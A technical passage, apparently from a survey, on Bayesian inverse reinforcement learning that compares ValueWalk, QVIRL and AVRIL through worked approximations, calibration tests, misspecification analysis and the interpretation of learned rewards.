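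None of this requires an inner planning loop, so computing the gradient of the posterior takes little computation. ValueWalk uses the gradient for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows it to propose distant but still probable points. On a grid with 9 states, ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 0.86 for PolicyWalk. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk took 246. A version of PolicyWalk with the same gradient-based sampler took 18.4 seconds, so avoiding planning accounts for a factor of about 24. On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no significant difference between the ValueWalk and PolicyWalk posteriors.

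The expert on that grid always headed for a goal that ended the episode. The samples also showed that the goal's reward was probably positive, but could be mildly negative if the other states' rewards were negative too, because the expert might be escaping those states. Separate distributions for each state would not capture this dependence between rewards.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a Q-network. This took 2 to 19 hours for CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, mostly on a graphics card, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk is therefore most useful as a reference for judging faster approximations. It has also been used on small problems that need accurate uncertainty estimates. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it to choose demonstrations because the paper found a variational method's uncertainty too unreliable.

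### A joint distribution over action values

QVIRL replaces the sampling with a network, which Bajgar and colleagues call the encoder. For each state–action pair, the encoder returns a mean μ, the logarithm of a standard deviation, and a four-number embedding. The covariance formula given earlier, with a squared-exponential kernel, computes covariances from the standard deviations and embeddings, so any finite set of action values has a joint Gaussian distribution. On small grids, the method can store the means and covariances directly.

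If the reward depends only on the state, there are more action values than rewards, so the distribution over action values should have zero variance in some directions. In this case, QVIRL puts the distribution on the state values V*(s) and derives the rewards and action values from them.

### The maximum of uncertain values

Deriving the reward requires the largest action value in the next state, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of nearly the same mean and variance, using formulas that Charles Clark published in 1961. Suppose two action values have means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance c. Define

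ω² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c and ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω.

Here ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. With Φ for the standard normal cumulative distribution and φ for its density, the maximum M has

E[M] = μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν),

E[M²] = (μ₁² + σ₁²)Φ(ν) + (μ₂² + σ₂²)Φ(−ν) + (μ₁ + μ₂)ωφ(ν).

Take means of 2 and 1, variances of 1, and a covariance of 0.5. Then ω² = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and ν = 1, so Φ(ν) = 0.841, Φ(−ν) = 0.159 and φ(ν) = 0.242. The mean is

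2 × 0.841 + 1 × 0.159 + 0.242 = 2.083,

and the mean square is

5 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.159 + 3 × 0.242 = 5.250.

The variance is 5.250 − 2.083² = 0.91. The expected maximum is above 2 because the second action has a 0.159 probability of being better.

The covariance of M with any other action value Z is Φ(ν) times the first action's covariance with Z plus Φ(−ν) times the second's. Suppose the current action has a value with mean 2.5 and variance 1, leads to this next state for certain, and has covariances of 0.8 and 0.5 with the two next values. Its covariance with M is 0.841 × 0.8 + 0.159 × 0.5 = 0.752. With γ = 0.9, the reward has mean 2.5 − 0.9 × 2.083 = 0.625 and variance

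1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.752 + 0.81 × 0.91 = 0.38.

Without the covariance term, the variance would be 1.74. Two action values along a path can both be very uncertain while the reward between them is known fairly well.

With more than two actions, the method treats the maximum of the first two as Gaussian, takes the maximum of that and the third, and so on. For jointly Gaussian action values, Clark's mean and variance are exact for two actions but approximate for three or more, and the Gaussian shape is always an approximation. Hennig (2009), in *Expectation Propagation on the Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, found that the Gaussian fits well when one variable dominates or all are nearly identical, and badly when the true distribution of the maximum has several peaks or is strongly asymmetric. For example, if one action is worth exactly 0 and another has a standard normal value, the maximum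 can't be negative, but Clark's Gaussian puts about 25% of its probability below zero.

Kučera and Zimmermann (2026), in *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form*, tested the same recursion on a rover wheel that rests on the highest of five to seven uncertain points. For single wheel positions, the median standard deviation was within 1.4% of the simulated value. Over whole paths, it was 3.5% to 6.1% too low, mainly because of errors in the covariances between different maxima. QVIRL uses the same covariance rule to relate rewards at different states, so its rewards could have similar errors.

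Bajgar and colleagues also tried a simpler approximation, called max-mean, which uses the distribution of the next action with the highest mean. In the example above, it would give the next state a value of 2 instead of 2.083, and so a reward of 0.70 instead of 0.625. On a 3 × 3 grid, max-mean was accurate in most states, but in two, where the best next action was uncertain, it underestimated the value of the next state and overestimated the reward. Elsewhere it worked nearly as well as Clark's method, and they recommend it as a starting point for new implementations.

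Neither approximation can represent the skewed reward posteriors found by sampling on such a grid. Part of the skew probably comes from the Bellman equation. The maximum of several similar Gaussians has a longer tail towards high values. The equation subtracts this maximum, so the reward has a longer tail towards low values.

### The probability of the expert's choice

The likelihood needs the probability of the expert's action averaged over all the action values that q considers possible. This average has no exact formula. QVIRL uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*:

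P(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ over b of exp( −β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + (3/π²) β² v_ab) ),

where v_ab is the variance of the difference between the two action values. The more uncertain the difference, the closer the probabilities get to equality. For the two actions in the Clark example, with β = 1, the formula gives the better action a probability of 0.706. Numerical integration gives 0.697, and ignoring the uncertainty would give 0.731.

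With two actions, the only error comes from the standard approximation for averaging a sigmoid over a Gaussian. With more than two, the formula also averages each pairwise comparison separately and then combines the averages as if they were exact. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) lists the steps for a cruder version of the formula, which also ignores the uncertainty about every action except a. QVIRL avoids this last error because v_ab includes both variances and the covariance.

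Lu and colleagues note that the resulting probabilities need not add up to 1, so they rescale them. QVIRL's published formula omits this step, but the discrepancy can be small. For example, with β = 1, means of 2, 1 and 0, and a variance of 9 for the first action only, the probabilities add up to 0.994.

Bajgar and colleagues compared the formula with averages over 10,000 random samples for two actions. They judged it reasonably good, though less accurate as the correlation between the action values decreased. They also tried training directly on random samples, but this was slow and unstable and did not give competitive results, though they did little tuning.

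### A loss that resembles the ELBO

On a small grid, QVIRL minimises

− Σ over recorded choices of log P(a|s) + KL( q(R) ‖ p(R) ).

The divergence covers the rewards of all states and actions, including those absent from the demonstrations. Since both distributions are Gaussian, with means m_q and m_p and covariance matrices S_q and S_p, it has an exact formula,

½ [ tr(S_p⁻¹S_q) + (m_q − m_p)ᵀ S_p⁻¹ (m_q − m_p) − d + log( det S_p / det S_q ) ],

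where d is the number of rewards.

Bajgar and colleagues call this loss "ELBO-like". It differs from the ELBO in the first term: the ELBO averages the logarithm of the probability over q, while QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability. The table shows the consequences in the two-action example from the first section, where each episode ends after one action and the action values are the rewards. It compares the exact posterior with the minimum of QVIRL's loss, using the approximate formula for P(a|s).

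| | Exact, 8 of 10 | QVIRL, 8 of 10 | Exact, 80 of 100 | QVIRL, 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of R(a) − R(b) | 1.16 | 1.19 | about 1.34 | 1.57 |
| Variance of R(a) − R(b) | 0.45 | 1.55 | 0.06 | 1.30 |
| Variance of R(a) + R(b) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The variance of the sum is exactly right, so QVIRL, unlike AVRIL, leaves the common level of the rewards uncertain. But the variance of the difference hardly falls as evidence accumulates, and even with unlimited data it would settle near 1.26, when it should go to zero.

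This happens because the loss averages over q separately for each choice, as if the expert drew new action values every time. One expert with a moderate preference for a would choose it 80% of the time, and so would a varied population in which most prefer a strongly and some prefer b. The first term is the same in both cases, and the KL term favours the wider distribution, which is closer to the prior. The true ELBO penalises every reward in q that fits the whole record badly, which is why its best Gaussian had a variance of 0.44 for 8 choices in 10.

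The error is smaller when the expert visits each state only once. After a single choice of a, the variance should be 1.47, but QVIRL's loss gives 1.87. Bajgar and colleagues found QVIRL well calibrated on grids with 64 states and only 25 recorded choices, so those tests could easily miss the problem.

### Continuous states and the weight λ

With continuous states, no program can compute the divergence over all rewards. QVIRL evaluates it on a batch B of transitions and minimises

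(λ/|B|) KL( q(R_B) ‖ p(R_B) ) − Σ over expert choices in B of log P(a|s),

where R_B is the list of rewards in the batch. The weight λ is a setting that the user must choose, because Bayes' theorem no longer fixes the balance between the two terms.

Bajgar and colleagues criticise AVRIL for being sensitive to its hyperparameter λ and say that QVIRL has "no such hyperparameter". It is true that QVIRL has no weight on the consistency between rewards and action values, because the Bellman equation enforces it. But the continuous version has a λ on the KL term, which they acknowledge is unfortunate. They describe the method as robust to this weighting, but their sensitivity experiment varies only β.

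The choice of transitions matters too, because the KL term acts only on those in the batch. The auxiliary transitions that Bajgar and colleagues recommend can come from existing records of other behaviour or from trial runs. The actions in them do not need to be good, because the Bellman equation holds for every action. These transitions also carry information about the environment, since a step from an unfamiliar state into a familiar one links the values of the two states. Where new trials are impossible, as with AVRIL's hospital patients, QVIRL depends on whatever non-expert records already exist.

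Each transition usually supplies only one next state, which QVIRL uses in place of the average over all possible next states. This is exact in a deterministic environment but can give the wrong reward in a stochastic one. In the earlier example of an action with two equally likely next states, the true reward is 0, but the two kinds of transition imply rewards of −0.9 and 0.9. Under a standard normal prior, each transition considered separately adds ½ × 0.81, or about 0.41, to the divergence. Bajgar and colleagues point out that many similar transitions improve the training signal. Having more of them helps the estimated mean, but the penalty remains because squared errors do not cancel.

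For Lunar Lander and Highway, the prior is a Gaussian process over states and actions, and training adjusts its scales along with the encoder. Training can therefore reduce the divergence by moving the prior towards q as well as by moving q towards the prior. For Atari, the prior is fixed and compares images by small patches, overall brightness pattern and movement between frames, with weights set by hand for each game.

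### Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL, IQ-Learn, an ensemble of IQ-Learn models and behavioural cloning on Lunar Lander and Highway. Lunar Lander has eight state measurements and four actions. In Highway, a simulated car changes lanes and speed among other vehicles, with 25 measurements and five actions. The experts were trained networks that chose actions using the Boltzmann formula, with β = 3 in Lunar Lander and β = 5 in Highway.

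QVIRL reached roughly expert-level returns with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its results varied less over ten runs. The other methods caught up on average once they had 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. From a single trajectory, QVIRL also gave high probabilities to held-out expert actions, while the other methods overfitted at first. QVIRL trained in 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, which makes it far more practical than ValueWalk.

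QVIRL had the advantage of using the same β that generated the demonstrations. In a separate test of wrong β values on grids, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, a β below the true value gave the best results.

For Atari, each method received 20 demonstrations from an expert playing Pong or Space Invaders. The input was four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. QVIRL trained a convolutional network on these frames together with the rest of the encoder, and Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels. Bayesian REX also used Atari frames, but it needed rankings and froze its image network before computing a posterior. The table shows mean game scores and the mean log-likelihood of held-out expert actions, with standard errors.

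| Method | Pong: score | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: score | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 ± 0.49 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 ± 0.05 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 ± 2.27 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 ± 1.79 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 ± 3.80 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 ± 0.07 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 ± 0.12 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 ± 1.04 |

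QVIRL scores slightly below IQ-Learn in both games, but the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Pong barely distinguishes the methods, since behavioural cloning also scores 19.1. Still, the results show that adding a distribution over action values to a network of this size need not make the policy much worse. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders on one graphics card.

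QVIRL's log-likelihoods are much higher than the other methods', but the comparison is uneven. QVIRL's figures use probabilities averaged over its uncertainty, which its loss also optimises, while the other methods' figures come from single estimates. Averaging makes extreme probabilities milder, whereas a single overconfident mistake can greatly lower a point estimate's log-likelihood. Both games have six actions, so if the figures are averages per action, as in Lunar Lander and Highway, uniform guessing would give −1.79, better than any method in the table. QVIRL is much less overconfident than the other methods here, but its predictions of individual actions are still poor. Neither the scores nor the likelihoods test the derived rewards.

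## Testing whether the posterior is right

A reward posterior can be wrong because the approximation is poor. It can also be wrong because the expert does not behave as the model assumes, and then even the exact posterior is misleading. To test the approximation, a researcher can take these steps:

1. On problems small enough for a sampler, compare the fitted distribution with a long sampling run.
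2. Simulate many experts with known rewards, and count how often the 90% intervals contain the true reward.
3. Repeat both tests for different values of every setting that the user has to choose.
4. Score the method's predictions of expert choices that it did not see in training.
5. Add demonstrations, and check that the uncertainty falls for whatever they are informative about and stays high elsewhere.

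### Sampling runs and interval counts

Sampling makes a good reference because it does not require choosing a family of distributions in advance. A long enough run of ValueWalk can reproduce a skewed posterior or one with several peaks.

Checking interval coverage requires only simulated experts. One draws a reward from the prior, simulates demonstrations, fits the posterior, and checks whether its 90% interval contains the drawn reward. If the posteriors are exact, the interval contains it in 90% of repetitions. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that covers all interval widths. It draws M samples from each posterior and counts how many fall below the true value. Over many repetitions, every count from 0 to M should be equally common.

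The result depends on which quantity is tested. In the two-action example, the expert picked action a 8 times out of 10. If the exact posterior is right, the mean-field fit's 90% interval contains the true value about 79% of the time for a single reward, 67% for the sum of the two rewards, and 97% for their difference. Testing only single rewards would understate how often the interval for the sum misses the truth, and would wrongly suggest that the interval for the difference is too narrow, when it is too wide. Sums and differences are therefore worth testing too, especially the total reward of whole plans.

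A method that ignores the demonstrations and always returns the prior can also pass. Its 90% intervals still contain the true reward 90% of the time, because the true rewards are drawn from that prior. Modrák and colleagues show that checks on the unknowns alone can never detect this failure. They recommend also ranking a quantity that involves the data, such as the likelihood of all the demonstrations. The true reward produced the demonstrations, so it usually makes them more likely than a random draw from the prior does. If the method returns prior samples, the true reward's likelihood will therefore rank too high too often.

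### Why good predictions and good policies are weak evidence

Suppose the expert picks a in 80 of 100 choices. The exact posterior for the difference between the rewards has a variance of about 0.06, while QVIRL's loss gives 1.30, more than twenty times as much. But QVIRL's mean is also higher, so after averaging over the uncertainty, both distributions predict that the expert will pick a 79% of the time. Scoring held-out choices one at a time would therefore not distinguish the two distributions, however many choices were scored.

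A worse posterior can get a better score on new data. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a straight line to 100 points whose noise grew with the input, using a model that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07. They then progressively widened an approximation to this posterior, which raised the score because the extra uncertainty made up for noise the model left out. The best-scoring version had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, so someone who trusted the score would no longer conclude that the slope was positive. They also found similar reversals when the model was correct.

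A good policy is even weaker evidence that the posterior is right. If the agent maximises the posterior mean reward, the posterior's spread doesn't affect the policy, even if every standard deviation is multiplied by 100. Potential-based shaping of the mean reward wouldn't change the optimal policy either. Behavioural cloning reaches expert level in Lunar Lander with enough demonstrations, and it has no reward posterior. A bad policy is more informative, since it suggests that the mean reward is wrong.

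### AVRIL and QVIRL on 100 random grids

The QVIRL paper makes the most direct comparison. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 grids and drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. For each grid, they simulated five demonstrations of five steps from a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2. They fitted AVRIL and QVIRL and used 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference.

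| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance to ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Difference from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

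The policy difference is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100.

AVRIL's intervals were much too narrow, and its means were too close to the prior. Its predictions of the expert's behaviour were nearly as close to the reference as QVIRL's, yet the policy that maximised AVRIL's mean reward did worse than acting at random. Scoring only the predicted behaviour would have shown little difference between the two methods.

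QVIRL would also have scored 90% by returning its prior, because the prior was the distribution that generated the rewards. The prior's average log density for the true rewards would have been about −2.52, if the reported figures are averages per state. QVIRL and ValueWalk improved on that by less than 0.1, because 25 choices give little information about 64 rewards. AVRIL's −7.57 is far worse than the prior's score. The better evidence for QVIRL is its small distance from the reference and the return of its policy. Bajgar and colleagues do not report the prior's distance from the reference, so it is unclear how much of the 0.49 is due to learning.

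All three methods also had the advantage of the correct prior, β and transition probabilities. Real users cannot be sure that any of these is correct.

The rival method's developers ran the comparison, but they took steps to be fair to AVRIL. They chose λ, the weight on consistency between rewards and action values, to minimise AVRIL's distance from the reference on 10 separate grids. The original AVRIL updates its reward distribution only at states in the demonstrations, so they also wrote a version that uses the known transition probabilities and applies the prior and the consistency term to every state and action.

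That modification could have lowered AVRIL's coverage. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states. A table-based version of the original would leave the posterior unchanged at the other 39 or more, and if training started from the prior, those states alone would bring the coverage to about 55%. The original might therefore have scored higher than the modified AVRIL's 52%, but that would not make it a better method, since it would have learned nothing about the unvisited states.

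### Sensitivity to λ

Bajgar and colleagues studied λ more closely on a 3 × 3 grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and −30 at an obstacle. The prior for each state had mean 0 and standard deviation 66, and the methods used five demonstrations. The table compares three settings of the modified AVRIL.

| λ | AVRIL's posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Essentially the prior |
| 0.2 | Standard deviation below 0.2 in five of nine states, where ValueWalk's was between 40 and 64 |
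| 0.5 | Standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of nine states |

With the same data, a fivefold change in λ takes the method's posterior from almost complete uncertainty to near-certainty. Chan and van der Schaar give no rule for choosing λ. A user with a real expert can't tune it as Bajgar and colleagues did, because that requires the reference posterior. Tuning it for coverage would not work either, because a λ near zero returns the prior, which passes the coverage test.

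The variance collapses more than it should under the original objective. At the maximum of that objective, the variance is at least 1 − λ times the prior variance, so λ = 0.5 should leave at least half of it. The modification may be responsible. With five actions per state and a reward that depends only on the state, each reward enters five consistency terms. If the divergence from the prior counted each reward only once, the variance could reach zero at λ = 0.2, which would fit the results. However, this explanation is uncertain because Bajgar and colleagues describe both terms as covering all states and actions. The original AVRIL may be less fragile than the modified version, but its variance still depends on λ and not on the amount of data.

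QVIRL's weight on the prior in continuous problems still needs the same test.

### Does uncertainty fall in the right places?

Chan and van der Schaar describe AVRIL more favourably. On their 10 × 10 grid, its uncertainty was mostly high where the expert rarely went, and they present this as the epistemic uncertainty one would want.

This is weak support for two reasons. First, the experiment on this grid used tables instead of networks. A table entry for an unvisited state receives no updates, so it keeps its initial spread. A network shares its weights across states, so training on the visited states can change the spread anywhere. Second, the exact posterior does not always have a low spread where the expert goes. In the two-action example, each reward stays uncertain however many times the expert chooses. A better check is to add demonstrations and see whether the uncertainty about differences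 between action values shrinks while the uncertainty about their common level remains.

Active learning tests the posterior by using it to choose the state from which the expert should demonstrate next. Poor uncertainty estimates lead to uninformative demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues used Reward-EIG, a rule introduced in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025). For each possible starting state, the rule estimates how much a demonstration from there would reduce the entropy of the reward posterior on average, then picks the state with the largest reduction.

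On the random grids, the learner could request up to 30 five-step demonstrations. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about 10 requests. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty did not change enough in response to new data. This agrees with the earlier finding that copying AVRIL's data set ten times does not move the maximum of its objective. AVRIL also has no distribution over action values, so Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from its posterior and run a planner on each one, which would be impractical on larger problems.

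A poor rule for choosing demonstrations can cause the same symptom. An earlier rule selects demonstrations from states where the expert's predicted actions are most random. One of the 2025 paper's grids has a "jail" state that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert always acts at random and the rule keeps selecting jail. The comparison of AVRIL, QVIRL and ValueWalk used Reward-EIG for all three, so the difference between them must come from their posteriors.

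In Lunar Lander, Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL one demonstration, then let it request further ten-step demonstrations from a choice of 100 starting states. It learned much faster than with random requests, whether it used Reward-EIG or a rule that selects states where the current policy risks a large loss. This is the best available evidence that QVIRL's uncertainty is useful with a neural network. But choosing a request only requires ranking the states, and the ranking could well be the same if every standard deviation were half its correct value.

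A bound on performance is a stricter test, because it depends on the size of the uncertainty. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a robot decide whether it has seen enough demonstrations. For each reward sampled from the posterior, the method calculates how much worse the robot's policy is than the best policy for that reward. It then takes a high quantile of these losses and adds a margin for the limited number of samples, which gives an upper bound on the policy's loss under the true reward, which the robot cannot observe. The bounds were accurate in the paper's experiments, but they came from a sampler, and nobody has shown that bounds from AVRIL or QVIRL are accurate too.

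### A wrong β

All these tests use simulated experts who follow the assumed model. Modrák and colleagues warn that such simulations cannot reveal a mismatch between the model and the process behind real data. ValueWalk cannot reveal one either, because it samples from the posterior of the same model.

The simplest mistake is to assume the wrong β. Bajgar and colleagues simulated experts with four values of β, giving behaviour from random to optimal, and fitted QVIRL to each expert using each of the four values. They used 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and repeated the experiment 30 times. They measured the gap between the expert's and the learner's probability of taking the best action. Guessing β slightly too low was safer than guessing too high, but using the true β mattered more with more demonstrations.

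In theory, a wrong β barely harms the policy. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, a learner who assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the expert's suboptimality grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch adds very little suboptimality.

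A wrong β can still make the posterior badly calibrated. Suppose the true β is 1 and the expert picks action a 80% of the time, so the true reward difference is 1.39. A learner that assumes β = 2 will settle on a difference of 0.69. After 10,000 choices, it will correctly prefer a, but its 90% interval will be about 0.67 to 0.71, far from 1.39. QVIRL's sensitivity study would not have detected this error because it measured action probabilities, not whether the intervals covered the true rewards. Bajgar and colleagues suggest inferring β together with the action values in future work. That would help only if the prior is informative about the scale of the rewards, since the choices depend on the product of β and the rewards.

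### A wrong model of the expert

Mistakes about the form of the model can be worse. Skalse and Abate show that with unlimited data, the Boltzmann model still finds the right optimal policies if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A smoker who wants to quit but usually smokes breaks this condition, and the model will infer a preference for smoking. Assuming a perfectly optimal expert is worse, since that model tolerates no error.

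The standard remedy in statistics is a posterior predictive check, which simulates behaviour from the fitted model and compares it with the observed behaviour. With a flexible reward, this check can miss a wrong model. For any fixed policy that gives every action some probability, we can set βQ*(s,a) equal to log P(a|s) and solve the Bellman equation for a reward that gives this Q*. So if the reward may be any function of state and action, the Boltzmann model can fit the smoker perfectly, and more demonstrations in the same environment will never contradict the model.

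When the class of rewards is restricted, a poor fit to the expert's choices can reveal a modelling error. In the two-drug example, the linear reward predicted an even split between one drug and none, while the expert chose the drug 73% of the time. That misfit would show the user that the reward class or the model of the expert was wrong. A neural network would remove the misfit even if the fault lay in the model of the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the outcome, an inferred reward that is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

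Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that, without further assumptions, we cannot learn the model of the expert from the same data as the reward. An agent that maximises a reward R behaves exactly like one that minimises −R, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which reward the agent wants. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the two are about equally simple. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises the result as ruling out learning both from one data set with a preference for joint simplicity. Learning both requires some outside knowledge, such as the assumption that people usually try to get what they want.

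The same paper makes the warning about wrong discount factors precise. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of at least about 0.5 from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated.

Shaping can turn a small error in the discount factor γ into a much larger error in the inferred reward. Suppose the true γ is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. The learner may add any term 0.91 E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to its reward without changing the choices it predicts. Under the true γ, this term does not fully cancel and leaves a bonus of 0.01 E[Φ(s')]. If Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the inferred reward contains a false bonus of 10 for entering that state.

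These are worst cases, and a Bayesian prior makes many of them unlikely. If typical rewards have a standard deviation of 3, a potential of 1,000 is practically impossible. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. But this protection comes from the prior, and the data will not correct a wrong prior.

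Recent work relaxes the assumptions about the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the expert to pursue a slightly wrong version of the objective, in which case its results hold for the reward the expert actually pursues. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning the task, whereas earlier models assumed the person's policy stays fixed. A predictive check could be useful here, because a fixed Boltzmann policy cannot reproduce behaviour that improves over time.

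### Problems too large for a reference

Bajgar and colleagues measured coverage and distance from the reference only on grids, where QVIRL can store its means and covariances without a neural network. They report returns and held-out likelihoods for Lunar Lander and Highway, and active learning results for Lunar Lander. For Atari they report only returns and likelihoods. None of these results shows whether a 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time. Chan and van der Schaar had no true reward to compare with on the hospital data, and they name guarantees on the distance from the true posterior as a goal for later research.

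A test at the scale of Lunar Lander looks feasible. ValueWalk takes hours there, which is manageable for a few reference runs. Interval counting would need a few hundred reward functions drawn from the prior and a newly trained expert for each, but no sampler. QVIRL adjusts the prior during training in Lunar Lander, so it would first have to be changed to keep the prior fixed, as the test requires. For Atari, training an expert for every sampled reward would take far more compute, and a reward drawn at random over screen images might not produce a recognisable game.

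## Reading a learned reward: what linear models show and networks hide

Chan and van der Schaar wanted AVRIL to show what intensive-care doctors value, as well as predict what they do. Because the reward function was a neural network, they had to query it point by point. They took an otherwise average patient, varied the blood-oxygen level, and plotted the network's reward for putting the patient on a ventilator. The reward became much higher as oxygen fell below the intensive-care average, which makes medical sense.

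This curve covers only one kind of patient, and someone with low blood pressure might have a different one. With 20 measurements at 10 levels each, varying just two at a time around the average takes 19,000 queries. Some of those queries describe patients who hardly ever occur, so the network has to extrapolate their rewards. Shaping also complicates the reading because it adds −Φ(s) to the reward of every action in a state, so the reward for ventilation can rise at low oxygen only because Φ is low there. Subtracting the reward for not ventilating removes this term, although a difference in the expected next value of Φ can remain.

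Chan and van der Schaar also fitted a linear reward that depends only on the patient's state, with one weight per measurement. The largest weight was for blood pressure, a well-known indicator of health. They call neural networks "inherently black box" and suggest that linear models may perform slightly worse but give more insight.

### A linear reward with a neural policy

In this version only the reward is linear, and the policy still comes from a neural Q-network. A linear reward restricts the model less than a linear policy would, because a policy also has to account for where each action leads.

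Suppose the reward is the patient's blood pressure, and a drug raises it in moderate dehydration but lowers it in mild or severe dehydration. The best policy gives the drug only in the middle range. A linear policy scores each action with a constant plus a multiple of the dehydration level. The difference between two such scores is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so the policy can switch from no drug to the drug but not back. A neural Q-network can learn both switches while the reward stays linear.

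Unless someone adds a suitable feature, a linear reward can only rise or only fall as blood pressure increases, whereas doctors treat both very low and very high pressure. Chan and van der Schaar report accuracy only for the neural reward, so we don't know how much accuracy the linear one loses. Accuracy might not reveal a poor fit anyway, because AVRIL only penalises disagreement between the reward and the action values. The Q-network can therefore predict the doctors' actions well even if the linear reward fits badly.

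### When a weight misleads

The size of a weight depends on the feature's units. The weight for the same feature is much smaller per millimetre of mercury than per standard deviation, so ranking weights means little unless the features have a common scale.

Correlated features are a harder problem. Suppose a reward uses two blood-pressure measurements, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to variance 1, with a correlation of 0.98. Here are three possible pairs of weights:

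| w₁ | w₂ | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Only the first measurement matters |
| 0 | 1 | Only the second measurement matters |
| 2 | −1 | The first is good and the second is bad |

The reward in the top row differs from each of the others by x₁ − x₂, up to sign. This difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.98 = 0.04, so its standard deviation is 0.2, while the rewards have standard deviations of about 1. The three rewards would therefore lead to very similar behaviour.

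Suppose both weights have standard normal priors, and there are enough demonstrations to reduce each weight's standard deviation to 0.2 if the features were uncorrelated. The demonstrations add 25 to each diagonal entry of the precision matrix and 25 × 0.98 = 24.5 to each off-diagonal entry, and the prior brings the diagonal entries to 26. Inverting this matrix gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.59 and the pair a correlation of −0.94, but the sum of the weights has a standard deviation of only 0.20. The demonstrations show how much blood pressure matters overall, but not how to divide the weight between the two measurements. A mean-field fit would give each weight a standard deviation of 1/√26, or 0.20, so both would look well determined.

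Shaping can change a weight without changing any decision, even when the reward depends only on the state. Treatment does not affect a patient's age. With γ = 0.9, choose the potential Φ(s) = −10 × age. Over a stay of a few days age is practically constant, so shaping adds

0.9 × (−10 × age) + 10 × age = age

to the reward. The weight on age goes up by 1, and a different potential could move it by any other amount. Only the prior determines this weight, so a large value would not show that the doctors prefer older patients.

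The features can also be unreadable. In Bayesian REX, for example, each of the 64 weights multiplies one output of an image network. One could replace those outputs with 64 different mixtures of them and adjust the weights to get exactly the same reward. A weight of 0.3 on output 17 therefore can't be interpreted until someone works out what output 17 responds to.

### Saliency maps and edited inputs

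In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward networks directly on the true rewards, which should be easier than inferring rewards from behaviour. They then examined the networks with saliency maps and counterfactual inputs. A saliency map marks the parts of the input that affect the reward most, either by taking the gradient with respect to each pixel or by blurring part of the image and recording the change in reward. A counterfactual input is one the researcher makes by hand to test a guess about the network.

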